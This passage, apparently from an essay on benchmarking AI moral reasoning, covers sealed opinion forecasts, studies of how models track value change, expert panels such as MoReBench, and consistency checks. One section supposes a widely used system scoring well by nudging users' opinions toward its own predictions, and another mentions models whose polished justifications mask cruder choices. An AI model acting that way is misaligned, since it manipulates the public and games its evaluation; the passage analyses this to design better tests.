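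The surviving texts could bias a benchmark in either direction, by making a society look more or less troubled by slavery than it was. Laws in much of the American South made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, so enslaved people, who had the most to say against slavery, wrote relatively little of what survives about it. But campaigners against slavery published a great deal, while people who accepted it without much thought had no reason to write about it. Later generations also chose what to keep, reprint and scan, and they may have preferred writers whose views won.

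Even with a cutoff model, the person running the test knows what happened later. They may pick only the issues on which views changed, or decide that an answer sounds right for 1913 because it resembles what people now believe about 1913. Fischhoff chose events that his students were unlikely to have heard of so that he could give them false endings. Benchmark designers could likewise use obscure disputes, such as a quarrel over poor relief in one county, and graders who don't know how the disputes ended.

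## Scoring predictions against later periods

A benchmark could ask a system what people will think in 2035 and score its answers when that year comes. This would be a fairer test of foresight than any test built on past centuries, because the outcome can't leak before it happens. However, it would take years, and it would still measure how well the system predicts opinion, whether or not that opinion is right.

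### Past and future held-out periods

A held-out period is a span of time whose data testers withhold from the system and use only to score it. If the period is in the past, a tester can, for example, give a forecasting method surveys up to 2010, ask it to predict opinion in 2018, and score the prediction the same day. Testers can repeat this for many periods, and the method's designers can learn from each one. But the designers already know which opinions changed, and nearly every current model was trained on text describing those changes. Models trained only on old text avoid part of this problem, but for most of them that text ends between 1913 and 1930. Regular opinion polling didn't begin until later in the 1930s, so a tester would have no survey to start from.

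With a future period, hindsight has nothing to work on. A team that wants to use one has to settle almost everything in advance:

1. Freeze the questions word for word, together with the population (such as adults living in the United States) and the survey method.
2. Freeze the system, and record its forecast for each question and each target date.
3. Seal the forecasts by leaving a dated copy with a registry that does not allow later changes.
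4. Fix the scoring rule and the baselines at the same time.
5. Wait for the survey, then score every question, including the embarrassing ones.

The easiest way to do this is to use questions from a survey that will run anyway, because its organisers have their own reasons to keep the wording stable.

The scoring rule should be proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns. Suppose a system assigns a 70% probability to most people accepting some practice by 2035. If the penalty is the distance between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not), reporting 70% has an expected penalty of 0.42 and reporting 100% has one of only 0.30, so the system scores better by overstating its confidence. Squaring the distance fixes this, because the expected penalty is then 0.21 for reporting 70% and still 0.30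 for reporting 100%.

A score also needs a baseline to compare it with. One baseline, "no change", predicts that opinion will stay where the last survey found it. Another, "trend continues", extends the trend from earlier surveys. Experts often fail to beat such baselines. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) found that social scientists were on average no more accurate than historical averages, random walks or straight-line trends, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Scientists did better if they knew the field, used simpler models and based their predictions on earlier data.

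### How long the wait is

Surveys contain random error because they reach only some of the people. If 1,000 people answer a question on which the public is evenly split, the standard error of the result is about 1.6 percentage points. For the difference between two such surveys it is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points. Two results must therefore differ by 1.96 times that, about 4.4 points, before a tester can tell them apart at the usual 95% level. An attitude that moves one point a year needs more than four years to get that far.

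Four years is also optimistic. If the true change is exactly 4.4 points, random error will hide it about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting a change requires one of about 6.3 points, which takes more than six years. Beating the trend baseline can take longer still. Suppose the trend is one point a year and a system predicts that it will slow to half a point. The gap between the two forecasts grows by only half a point a year, so it takes nearly nine years to reach 4.4 points.

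Quadrupling each survey from 1,000 to 4,000 people only halves the margin of error on a measured change, from 4.4 points to 2.2. Using many questions helps more, because a tester can compare average prediction errors across the whole set even when the change on any one question is unclear. The gain is smaller if one event shifts opinion on many of the questions at once.

By the time the results arrive, the developer will have replaced the system several times. A sealed test is therefore better for comparing forecasting methods than for choosing between this year's models.

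### A sealed forecast of American opinion

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) ran a test much like this one, using a statistical method instead of a language model. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, they forecast 102 moral opinions in the United States at two-year intervals up to 2030. They used the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about topics such as abortion, the death penalty and free speech, and registered their forecasts before its organisers released the next results.

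Strimling and colleagues base their method on the theory that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty persuade both conservatives and liberals, while arguments about authority or purity persuade mainly conservatives. An opinion should therefore gain support if people can easily defend it with arguments about harm, fairness or liberty. To measure this "argument advantage", the researchers gave people a list of stock arguments, such as that someone suffers or is denied their rights, and asked them to tick those that support each side of an issue. For each argument about harm, fairness or liberty, they took the share of people who ticked it for the opinion and subtracted the share who ticked it for the opposite view. The average of these differences, which lies between −1 and 1, determines the direction and speed of the predicted change in opinion.

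The method was first tried on a past held-out period, then on the sealed one. The table gives the average squared error in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Questions | No change | Trend continues | Argument advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2010 to 2018 | 63 | 44.9 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| From 2012 to 2018 | 63 | 44.7 | 27.8 | 25.1 |
| From 2014 to 2018 | 63 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 15.5 |
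| From 2016 to 2018 | 63 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Sealed, to 2021 | 60 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| Sealed, without 14 questions tied to news events | 46 | 21.3 | 18.3 | 15.7 |

In the past period, the method clearly beat the trend only when it predicted at least four years ahead, which is consistent with there being little change to predict over two years. If about 1,000 people answered each question, sampling error in the two surveys could account for as much as 5 of the 8.6 points in the "no change" column.

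The results for 2010 to 2018 probably look better than they should. Strimling and colleagues fitted their formula only to surveys through each starting year, but the ratings of the arguments were collected later. People who tick arguments for gay marriage after the country has accepted it may find them easier to think of than people would have in 2010. It is reassuring that the ratings hardly differ between old and young or between supporters and opponents, but only the sealed forecasts rule the problem out.

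The pandemic delayed the survey used to test those forecasts by a year, so the team extended them from 2020 to 2021. It also forced the organisers to replace home interviews with an online questionnaire, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. Some of the measured change must therefore come from the change in survey method. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol probably also shifted opinion on the police, on racism and on free speech for people who call for a military takeover. On that last topic, the argument method did worse than predicting no change.

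Even so, the sealed forecasts beat "no change" by a small but statistically clear margin. Their typical miss was about 5.4 points, compared with 5.7 for "no change", and they got the direction right for 68% of the questions. They only tied with the trend overall, but beat it when the 14 questions closest to the news were excluded. Strimling and colleagues chose those questions after the results were in, so that comparison deserves less weight. The forecasts for 2028 and 2030 are better tests, because short-lived shocks should matter less by then.

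The same idea seems to work far beyond the United States. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, found that argument advantage predicted how views on 33 moral issues had changed across 94 societies, though these changes were already on record. They needed to pool the societies because estimates for a single one are very noisy, sometimes based on just two surveys.

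### What current models know about change

Language models' ability to do this kind of forecasting depends partly on whether they can accurately describe how values have changed so far. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four recent models against World Values Survey data from 40 countries, each surveyed three or four times between about 1999 and 2023. The survey results are public and the models may well have been trained on them, so a poor result is more informative than a good one would have been.

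Daryani and colleagues tested separately how well models estimate a country's current values and how well they trace the way those values changed. They used ten survey questions to place each country on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and covers religion, obedience, abortion and national pride. The other runs from what the survey's researchers call survival values to self-expression and covers trust, happiness, homosexuality, signing petitions and political priorities. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. The models estimated what percentage of a country's adults would choose each answer, sometimes for a named year and sometimes not. Each model made every estimate ten times, and the team placed the averages on the same map.

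| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from a country's latest survey | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Average gap between the latest survey and the closest one, in years | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Share of the real movement, in ten countries that moved steadily | 56% | 45% | 58% | 68% |
| Reversals reproduced, out of six | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

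The models estimated countries' current positions well when given the country's name. Without the name, their answers were off by 0.49 to 0.62 units, so naming the country removed most of the error.

The models were worse at reflecting current values. For each of the 36 countries whose values had changed noticeably, Daryani and colleagues looked for the survey that best matched the model's undated answer. On average, that survey was 4.5 to 7 years older than the country's latest one. The latest surveys date from 2017 to 2023, so the answers lag even further behind the present. Liu and colleagues had found that models matched the newest survey best, but they looked only at countries whose opinions the models already represented well. Daryani and colleagues found the same for the average over all 36 countries. For individual countries, however, the newest survey was the best match in only 36%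 of cases for Claude and 42% for GPT, compared with 56% for Gemini and 58% for Qwen.

The lag is probably smaller than these averages suggest. A model's answers can't be matched to a survey later than the most recent one, so random error would make even a model with up-to-date knowledge appear to be behind. A model whose answers were ahead of the latest survey would get a lag of zero. The median lag is zero for Gemini and Qwen and about six years for GPT and Claude, so the evidence of a lag is stronger for GPT and Claude.

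When given the years, all four models underestimated how far the ten steadily moving countries had moved. They also estimated more change in the four most stable countries than the surveys found, although four countries are too few to prove much. A system that made the same errors when forecasting would predict too little change in fast-changing societies and too much in stable ones.

### The shuffling test

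Most countries in the study moved toward secular and self-expressive values, so a model could get the direction right for most of them by predicting that shift everywhere, without using any information about individual countries. For 83% to 92% of the countries that moved, the models' overall direction was within 90 degrees of the real one. To find out how much of this agreement came from the general trend, Daryani and colleagues shuffled each model's steps.

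A hypothetical country becomes more secular between its first and second surveys, with no other change, and then only more self-expressive between its second and third. On the map it moves straight up and then straight to the right. One model reproduces both steps, while another follows only the general trend and moves the country diagonally both times. The score for each step is the cosine of the angle between the model's movement and the real one, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction.

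| | Steps in the right order | Steps swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Model that knows the history | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Model that knows only the trend | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A score of 0.71 is less impressive than it looks because it stays the same when the steps are swapped. If a model can identify when a country changed course, putting the steps in the wrong order should lower its score.

For the real models, the right order beat the shuffled average by 0.12 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude, though Claude's result was only just statistically significant. The advantages for GPT (0.05) and Qwen (0.003) could easily be chance. Most of the countries had only two steps, so shuffling could only swap them. In the 14 countries with three steps, the predictions from Gemini, Claude and GPT all reflected the timing of change to some extent. When the researchers instead left out nine countries with incomplete data,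 only Gemini's did. Qwen's predictions came closest to the real amount of change in the steadily moving countries, but they never reflected its timing.

The test measures only the direction of change, not its size, so it would miss some kinds of knowledge about timing. For example, if a country moved in the same direction throughout, quickly at first and then slowly, a model that knew this would score the same in either order. The test is still useful in any benchmark of historical change, because it takes no extra work once the answers are collected and identifies systems that have learned only the direction in which the world has been moving.

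Reversals are the hardest cases for such a system. Six countries clearly turned back during the period: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. With four models, there were 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. Daryani and colleagues counted a success if a model's prediction turned at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Seven predictions turned sharply, but only four went far enough: Claude and GPT on Japan, GPT on Indonesia and Gemini on Jordan. Claude's prediction for Zimbabwe turned at the right time but covered only 19% of the distance.

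A forecaster can beat "trend continues" only by predicting at least some reversals or changes of pace. Models that seldom reproduce reversals already on record will probably do worse at predicting new ones. However, Daryani and colleagues point out that a model may hold historical knowledge that a simple survey question does not bring out, so a better prompt or a system that looks up past surveys might do better. The surveys also don't always show a clear pattern. The researchers could not classify half of the 40 countries because none of the categories (stable, steady or reversing) fitted them well enough.

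### A later public can be wrong too

If all these practical problems were solved and a system predicted the opinions of 2035 almost perfectly, it would have shown that it understands how opinion changes. But those opinions would still belong to one particular date, and they would be no more certain to be right because they came later.

Waiting to score the reformer of 1800 against a later key may help little. The reformer was right on all 100 questions when the majority was wrong on ten. Suppose that by 1900 the public has corrected four of its ten errors but has gone wrong on two questions it used to get right. The 1900 key then contains eight errors, so the reformer scores 92. The conformist, still giving the answers of 1800, disagrees with the new key on the six questions that changed and is still ahead with 94.

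In general, if the public of 1800 makes *E* errors, and later corrects *c* of them and adds *n* new ones, the reformer loses *E* − *c* + *n* points and the conformist loses *c* + *n*. Since the new errors lower both scores equally, the reformer scores higher only when the public has corrected more than half of its original errors (*c* > *E*/2). Markers could not know when that had happened without a separate way of telling which answers were right.

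A sealed forecast has an advantage over tests such as PG-Predict, which score the system's own values, because it can be scored on what the system expects people to think, whether or not the system agrees with them. The forecaster of 1650 who expected slavery to grow could have condemned it and still scored well, with no pressure to change their mind. This works only if the benchmark keeps the system's predictions separate from its own views and the benchmark's makers report the result as a forecasting score.

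### Whether future agreement is evidence

People who tell their opponents that they are on the wrong side of history seem to treat future opinion as an authority. Green (2018), in *The Right Side of History and Higher-Order Evidence*, argues that such appeals are sometimes more than rhetoric, and are best understood as appeals to higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has judged a matter rather than about the matter itself. A doctor who learns that she made a diagnosis after thirty hours without sleep has learned nothing new about the patient, but she has a reason to check her work. Learning that later generations will reject a view could likewise give people who hold it a reason to re-examine it. *Making Sense of the Right Side of History* (2022) argues that the appeal fails, even in a version that does not assume history follows a set course.

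An argument about slippery slopes shows more clearly when future agreement would count as evidence. People often oppose a mild practice because they think it will lead their descendants to adopt a more extreme one. Douglas (2010), in *Intertemporal Disagreement and Empirical Slippery Slope Arguments*, replies that if this prediction is true, it is some evidence that the extreme practice is acceptable. The descendants will presumably have tried the mild version, so they will know more about its risks and will have heard more of the arguments. One of his examples is an American preacher who opposed freeing slaves because black men might then become governors and judges. If the preacher was right about what later Americans would choose, he had a reason to wonder whether they might also be right to choose it.

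Douglas adds the condition that the change must not have corrupted the later people's judgement. If someone expects one packet of cigarettes to make them a regular smoker, that expectation isn't evidence that regular smoking is a good idea, because addiction would cause the change. The growth of the slave trade after 1650 also fails this condition. By 1750, Europeans had far more experience of the trade than their great-grandparents had, but many were also making money from it.

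How much a predicted change of opinion should count against a present verdict also depends on how sure one already was of that verdict. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 present verdicts are wrong, and that the public, a fairly good judge, will reverse 30% of the wrong verdicts but only 10% of the right ones over the next fifty years. It would then correct 30 verdicts and make 90 new mistakes, so even someone who knew for certain that the public would reverse a particular verdict should think that verdict only 25% likely to be wrong.

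On questions where today's verdict is no better than a coin toss, the same assumptions give 150 corrections and 50 mistakes, so a verdict that is later reversed would be 75% likely to be wrong. This fits Douglas's point that evidence from future opinion matters most on questions that are already uncertain. Such evidence can hardly overturn a judgement for which people have very strong reasons.

A forecast is weaker evidence than certain knowledge of the future. If a system predicts 80% of the reversals and wrongly predicts reversal for 20% of the verdicts that will stand, the 75% figure falls to 59% and the 25% figure to 14%. If the public reverses right and wrong verdicts equally often, as under drift, a prediction of reversal is no evidence that the verdict is wrong.

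The basis of a forecast also matters. Douglas expects later people to be better informed, but the forecasts by Strimling and colleagues rest on a model of persuasion in which the arguments stay the same and people sometimes change their minds when they come across them. These forecasts therefore don't draw on anything that later generations will discover. People who find the arguments from harm and fairness convincing can act on them now, while others learn from the forecast only that those arguments are likely to become more popular.

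Future agreement can therefore be a reason to re-examine a disputed verdict, but it is weak evidence, and its value depends too much on what caused the agreement for it to replace the answer key.

### When the system moves the opinion it predicts

A system that millions of people consult can change what they think, so in a real test it could score well by shifting opinion toward its predictions, without any foresight. Daryani and colleagues mention the possibility that language models are already reshaping cultural norms, and ProgressGym's PG-Coevolve task simulates this kind of influence.

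Suppose a system predicts that 52% of a country will accept some practice in 2035, and that the figure would be 50% if nobody consulted the system. If 40% of the country uses it and its answers make those users 5 points more accepting, national acceptance rises by 2 points, to 52%. The squared error falls from 4 to 0, although a survey of 1,000 people would be too small to detect the shift. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a system's answers favor the view that it predicts will prevail, they will help that view spread, and training the system to improve its score could strengthen this tendency.

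Some precautions are easy to take. The developer can keep the forecasts secret until the survey is over, so that they do not sway anyone, and can avoid using the score to train any system in public use. A frozen copy that nobody consults can make the forecasts, but this helps little if the public version has the same leanings.

Measuring the influence requires an experiment. The testers could recruit volunteers who already use the system and randomly give half of them a version that declines to discuss the questions on the test. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of 5 points would be just large enough to detect. The estimate would probably be too low, since people in the restricted group would still talk to friends and read articles that the system had influenced.

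The system could then make two forecasts, one for each group. If it were accurate only for the people it had talked to, its success would look more like persuasion than foresight. The experiment would also help with Douglas's condition, because the testers could read what the system had told its users and judge whether it had informed them or just pressed them until they agreed.

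## Expert panels as the standard

Waiting for a later public takes years and may only replace one period's mistakes with another's. Experts are available now, and some benchmark makers already use them instead of crowdworkers. A panel of moral philosophers could supply a verdict on each case, a list of considerations a good answer should address, or a grade for an answer's reasoning. Nearly all the evaluations in the survey of 69 papers test models on their verdicts, but lists and grades depend less on current majority opinion than verdicts do.

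A panel in 1800, asked what matters when a merchant decides whether to invest in a slave ship, might have listed the merchant's duty to support a family, the deaths on the voyage, and what the captives would say. A panellist who accepted the trade could still agree that a serious answer must address the deaths, so an abolitionist's answer could get full marks from people who rejected its conclusion. Grades for reasoning work similarly, since people can often recognise a careful argument for a view they don't hold. But the majority's views still have some influence on what gets listed. If asked about a man who beats his horse, the same panel might have listed the owner's property rights and the effect on children watching, but not the horse's suffering.

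### MoReBench

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) built *MoReBench*, a large benchmark of this kind with 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria for judging how a model reasons about them. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, and in others an AI system has to act on its own.

Fifty-three experts wrote the criteria. About 64% had a doctorate, and the others had a lower degree and professional experience related to moral philosophy. For each case, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria and weighted each one from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for something essential. A second expert then edited the list.

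In one case, a climbing team is collecting data for medical research in the Himalayas. A climber called Alex shows early signs of altitude sickness, and the leader must decide whether to turn back. The 20 criteria have a total weight of 51, ignoring minus signs. An answer earns 3 points for weighing the research against a colleague's well-being, 2 for noticing that grant money is at risk, and 3 for reaching a clear conclusion. It loses 3 if it recommends leaving Alex behind. An answer could earn all 51 points whether it favours turning back or pressing on.

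A language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. When its decisions were checked against those of human experts on 100 cases, it scored about 76% in its weakest category, on a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken matches. Chiu and colleagues mainly graded the reasoning that models write before their final answer, although only a summary of it was available for several commercial models.

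On average, the 14 models tested met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about logical process, which includes explaining how competing considerations lead to the conclusion. (These averages come from the paper's results for each model, and its text gives slightly lower figures.) The largest model in a family often scored below a smaller one, perhaps because small models write out more of their working. Scores barely correlated with results on mathematics or coding tests.

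To check that the criteria don't favour one side, Chiu and colleagues had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. However, the researchers had assigned the first set's conclusions at random, so this comparison could miss a bias toward the popular side. If every list gave 0.64 to the conclusion most people prefer and 0.44 to the other, both sets would still average about 0.54, because each would contain about half of the popular conclusions. Comparing the scores of popular and unpopular conclusions would be a better check, and the only new data it would need is a poll.

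Present consensus also enters through the instructions. Reviewers were to remove criteria that assume "claims that a substantial portion of moral philosophers disagree with". This sensibly guards against one expert's pet views, but it would also have removed most early criticism of slavery. Another instruction counts illegal advice as a fault. In the United States in 1800, that would have included advice to hide someone who had escaped from slavery, which federal law forbade. The list for the climbing case takes off 3 points for claiming that one option is universally correct. That is reasonable for the climbing case, but a similar criterion for the slave ship case would have lowered the abolitionist's score.

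### The 2026 reanalysis

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low scores were partly due to the criteria. The instructions called for criteria that fit most good answers, not just one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 criteria against that rule and propose new wording for those that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the changes. This process changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

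Some rise was inevitable, because looser criteria are easier to meet. The new test also separates models poorly, since Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. In a test of moral progress, the generality rule would also lead a strict reviewer to replace new moral considerations with more general ones, because a new consideration belongs to only one line of argument when someone first raises it.

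Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write criteria, as the panel had. Lists by three leading models covered 84–89% of the experts' criteria, while the same models' ordinary answers covered only 68–72%. A model's answer may therefore leave out considerations that the model can list when asked for criteria. The overlap also suggests that the experts' lists contain little that models can't get from existing writing. The models added many points of their own, but the largest group concerned framing and practical wisdom, such as separating facts from assumptions.

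A system's good written reasoning may also have little to do with what it chooses. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that some gave sophisticated moral justifications for choices that reflected a much cruder level of moral thinking. A panel that grades only the justification would miss this mismatch.

### When nobody points out what matters

Whoever writes a test case has already decided much of what is relevant. A typical case leaves out irrelevant details, uses loaded verbs such as "steal", and ends by asking for a decision. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) call this pre-highlighting in *Discerning What Matters*, where they tried to find out how much it helps language models.

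In the first experiment, members of the public and six models answered 12 cases from existing research. They had to identify the relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would want to know. Then 590 people recruited online compared pairs of answers on each task. The second experiment used 12 new cases that contained irrelevant details and avoided loaded language. It also included answers by professional philosophers, and 586 people judged the results.

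The table shows how often judges would prefer a model's answer to the public's when asked which better identified the relevant features. The percentages are calculated from the odds Kilov and colleagues report, and a dash means there was no statistically clear difference.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
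| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

No model did significantly worse than the public at any of the five tasks on the published cases, but on the new ones, three did worse at identifying what mattered, and two of those also did worse at weighing it. Highlighting may not explain the whole drop, because models could have seen the published cases in training and the human answers came from different people. All six models are long out of date.

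The design is still promising for testing moral progress. A wrong that society hasn't noticed will seem like an irrelevant detail, as the fast-food meal does in the ETHICS example. A tester could mention such a detail in passing and see whether a system picks it up. But someone must then decide whether the detail deserved attention, and in these experiments members of the public decided.

Lay judges did not rate the philosophers' answers significantly higher than the public's on any task. The philosophers may have had no advantage, or the judges may have failed to recognise one. The experiment used answers from only nine philosophers, too few to tell which explanation is right.

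### Whether training improves moral judgement

The case for moral expertise is that philosophers spend years practising what good judgement seems to require, such as drawing distinctions and testing principles against awkward examples. Some evidence suggests that this practice makes them better reasoners. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than schoolteachers did. But according to Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), a defence of expert intuitions has to show that philosophers' moral intuitions differ from other people's and are less open to irrelevant influences.

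In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of hypothetical cases affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. Their later study compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. One question described a disease expected to kill 800 people. A safe programme would save 200, while a risky one had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Another question described a nuclear accident in the same way.

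When the options were described by how many people would die, 79% of the philosophers chose the risky programme, but only 32% did when the same options were described by how many would be saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

A majority vote makes such an effect worse. If ten of these philosophers voted independently, at least six would choose the risky programme about 96% of the time with the first wording and 6% of the time with the second, so the answer key would depend almost entirely on the wording.

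The order of the cases also affected ratings. Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, either diverting it with a switch so that it killed one person or putting one person in its path. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two acts equally when the switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second. The figures for the other philosophers were 42% and 52%. The comparison included only 99 specialists, so they may not really be more suggestible than their colleagues, but it showed no sign that specialising protected them. Asking participants to reflect and making them wait 15 seconds didn't reduce the effects either.

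One reply is that "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the safe programme a sensible choice under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the gap should then have been just as large for the second question people saw, but it was smaller. A more important qualification is that general principles seem somewhat steadier than verdicts. The doctrine of double effect holds that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect. In the 2012 study, philosophers' support for it ranged from 46% to 62% depending on the order of the cases. The later study found no such shift, although seeing different cases did affect philosophers' support for another principle.

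In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and lay people. By a strict standard, one effect clearly influenced the philosophers and two influenced the lay people, but the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. An actor-observer bias that Tobia and colleagues had reported in philosophers did not appear in either group. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may have an advantage in some cases, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

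This evidence is fairly damaging for panels that give quick verdicts on puzzle cases. It is less damaging for panels that list considerations, because a panellist can add to a list after seeing the other wording. A panel that gives verdicts should see each question in more than one wording and order, and the benchmark's makers should treat answers that change as unsettled.

### Experts belong to the present

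Careful experts can still share the assumptions of their time, including those about where morality is going. Vox once asked 15 experts on philosophy and public policy what people do now that will be unthinkable in 50 years. *What Do We Do Now That Will Be Unthinkable in 50 Years?* excerpts two of the answers, the war on drugs and self-driving cars. In *Why Moral Progress Is Not Inevitable*, written for The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Ilya Somin noticed that all but one of the experts expected history to move toward the views they already held.

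That can be reasonable, since someone who thinks the arguments against the drug war are good may expect them to persuade others. Vox also asked for essays, which probably encouraged people to make a case. But if nearly every forecast agrees with the forecaster's own values, the forecasts are better evidence of those values than of what will happen in the next 50 years.

Only the political theorist Jacob Levy rejected the question. He pointed out that the transatlantic slave trade and the Holocaust were new in their time, not leftovers from a more primitive age, and suggested looking back in 50-year steps and counting the old errors that had returned and the new ones that had appeared. Somin agrees and adds other examples, including twentieth-century mass conscription, which he considers close to slavery. Many people would not call conscription a moral decline, so even a list of past reversals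 depends partly on who writes it.

### Scoring a split of six to four

Suppose that ten philosophers answer three questions. Six say that farming octopuses for food is acceptable, and four say that it is wrong. All ten accept a second practice, which nobody has thought to criticise, and all ten say that it is wrong to rob beggars. Suppose also that the four are right about octopuses and that everyone is mistaken about the second practice.

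The benchmark could count only the majority's answers as correct, or accept any answer that at least three panellists gave. The conformist, the reformer and the blunderer from the test of 1800 also take this test. The blunderer again repeats the majority's errors and approves of robbing beggars.

| System | Majority rule | Range of reasonable answers | In fact right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformist | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
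| Reformer | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Blunderer | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Accepting any answer within the panel's range moves the reformer from last place to a tie with the blunderer. It can't raise the reformer further, because nobody on the panel gave the reformer's answer about the uncriticised practice. It also gives every system the mark on the octopus question, even one that tossed a coin. Grading the reasons could distinguish that system from one that had thought about what octopuses can feel.

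The majority rule can also go wrong by chance, as it can with five crowdworkers. If 60% of all qualified philosophers thought octopus farming wrong, a random panel of ten would still have a majority on the other side about 17% of the time.

### Design choices and their costs

Including experts from different traditions is the obvious way to make a panel less parochial. In *MoReBench*, 83% of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in a post also titled *MoReBench*, suggest repeating the work across other cultures. A Buddhist or Confucian philosopher might list considerations that the others would miss. But fewer criteria would meet a rule requiring broad agreement, so a mixed panel may produce a blander list unless the rule is relaxed. Mixing traditions also wouldn't remove any bias the experts share from living at the same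 time.

When panellists grade arguments, the organisers can hide who wrote them and when. This makes it harder for panellists to reward an argument because its side won. However, any educated reader will recognise an argument against slavery, so hiding the date works best for obscure disputes.

The organisers can also publish how the whole panel split, with each side's reasons, instead of an average. Many expert methods aim for consensus instead. In 1964 RAND, an American research institute, used its Delphi method (unrelated to the AI model) to ask 82 authorities about the future. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) describes the method as a way of reaching consensus. In a benchmark of moral progress, seeking consensus could remove the minority view that matters most. Recording dissent makes it harder to rank systems by a single number, and it preserves bad minority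 views along with good ones. Publishing the reasons helps with the second problem, because later readers can check whether a dissenter had noticed something or was just being stubborn.

Finally, the organisers can ask the same questions again after five or ten years. They would need to keep the original members as well as recruit new ones, since otherwise a change might only mean that different people had joined. They should also repeat some questions within a few weeks. People in the kidney study changed some of their answers that quickly, and if a panel of philosophers were equally changeable, a shift of one vote in ten after a decade would mean little.

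## Tests of consistency and of the reasons for a change

Consistency tests compare a system's answers with one another, so they don't need an expert panel's verdicts. If two answers can't both be right, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

### Four ways to compare answers

The simplest test is to ask the same question in different words. A tester can also ask the system which features of a case matter, then change one it called irrelevant and check whether the verdict changes. Another test is to ask for comparisons. If a system finds A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, its answers don't fit any ranking. Finally, the tester can ask for a general principle and check whether the system's verdicts on cases that fall under it agree with it.

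A tester could examine a system that answers questions about how people may treat animals. The system says that causing serious suffering for a small benefit is wrong, and that an animal's species matters only as a sign of what the animal can feel. The tester asks it ten questions, each in two wordings. The tester then takes ten descriptions of how someone treats a dog, gets the system to agree that a pig would suffer just as much, and replaces the dog with a pig. The system also compares every pair of five practices, which gives ten sets of three practices, and judges ten cases of serious suffering for a small benefit.

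| Test | Comparisons | Violations | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings | 10 pairs | 1 | 5 |
| Dog replaced by pig | 10 pairs | 6 | 5 |
| Circular rankings | 10 sets of three | 2 | 2.5 |
| Principle against cases | 10 cases | 3 | 5 |

The last column is needed because the raw counts aren't comparable. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of them circular, so random answers would be circular a quarter of the time. Two circular results in ten is therefore hardly better than chance, while one mismatch in ten rewordings is much better than chance.

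The six violations in the second row are the most useful for a test of moral progress. Many people would probably answer the questions about dogs and pigs as the system did, in which case a benchmark labelled by majority vote would mark all of its answers correct. The consistency test finds a fault in those answers without an answer key, but it doesn't show how to correct the fault. The system could remove all six violations by condemning the treatment of the pigs or by accepting the same treatment of dogs. It could also treat species as morally relevant, and then the tester would have no irrelevant feature to swap.

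### Checks on answers that nobody can verify

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed a general version of this method for models that may come to know more than the people testing them. Each of their rules has the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …),

where the *x*s are questions and the *y*s are the true answers, which nobody needs to know. P is a relation between the questions that a person can check, and Q is a relation that must then hold between the true answers. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong.

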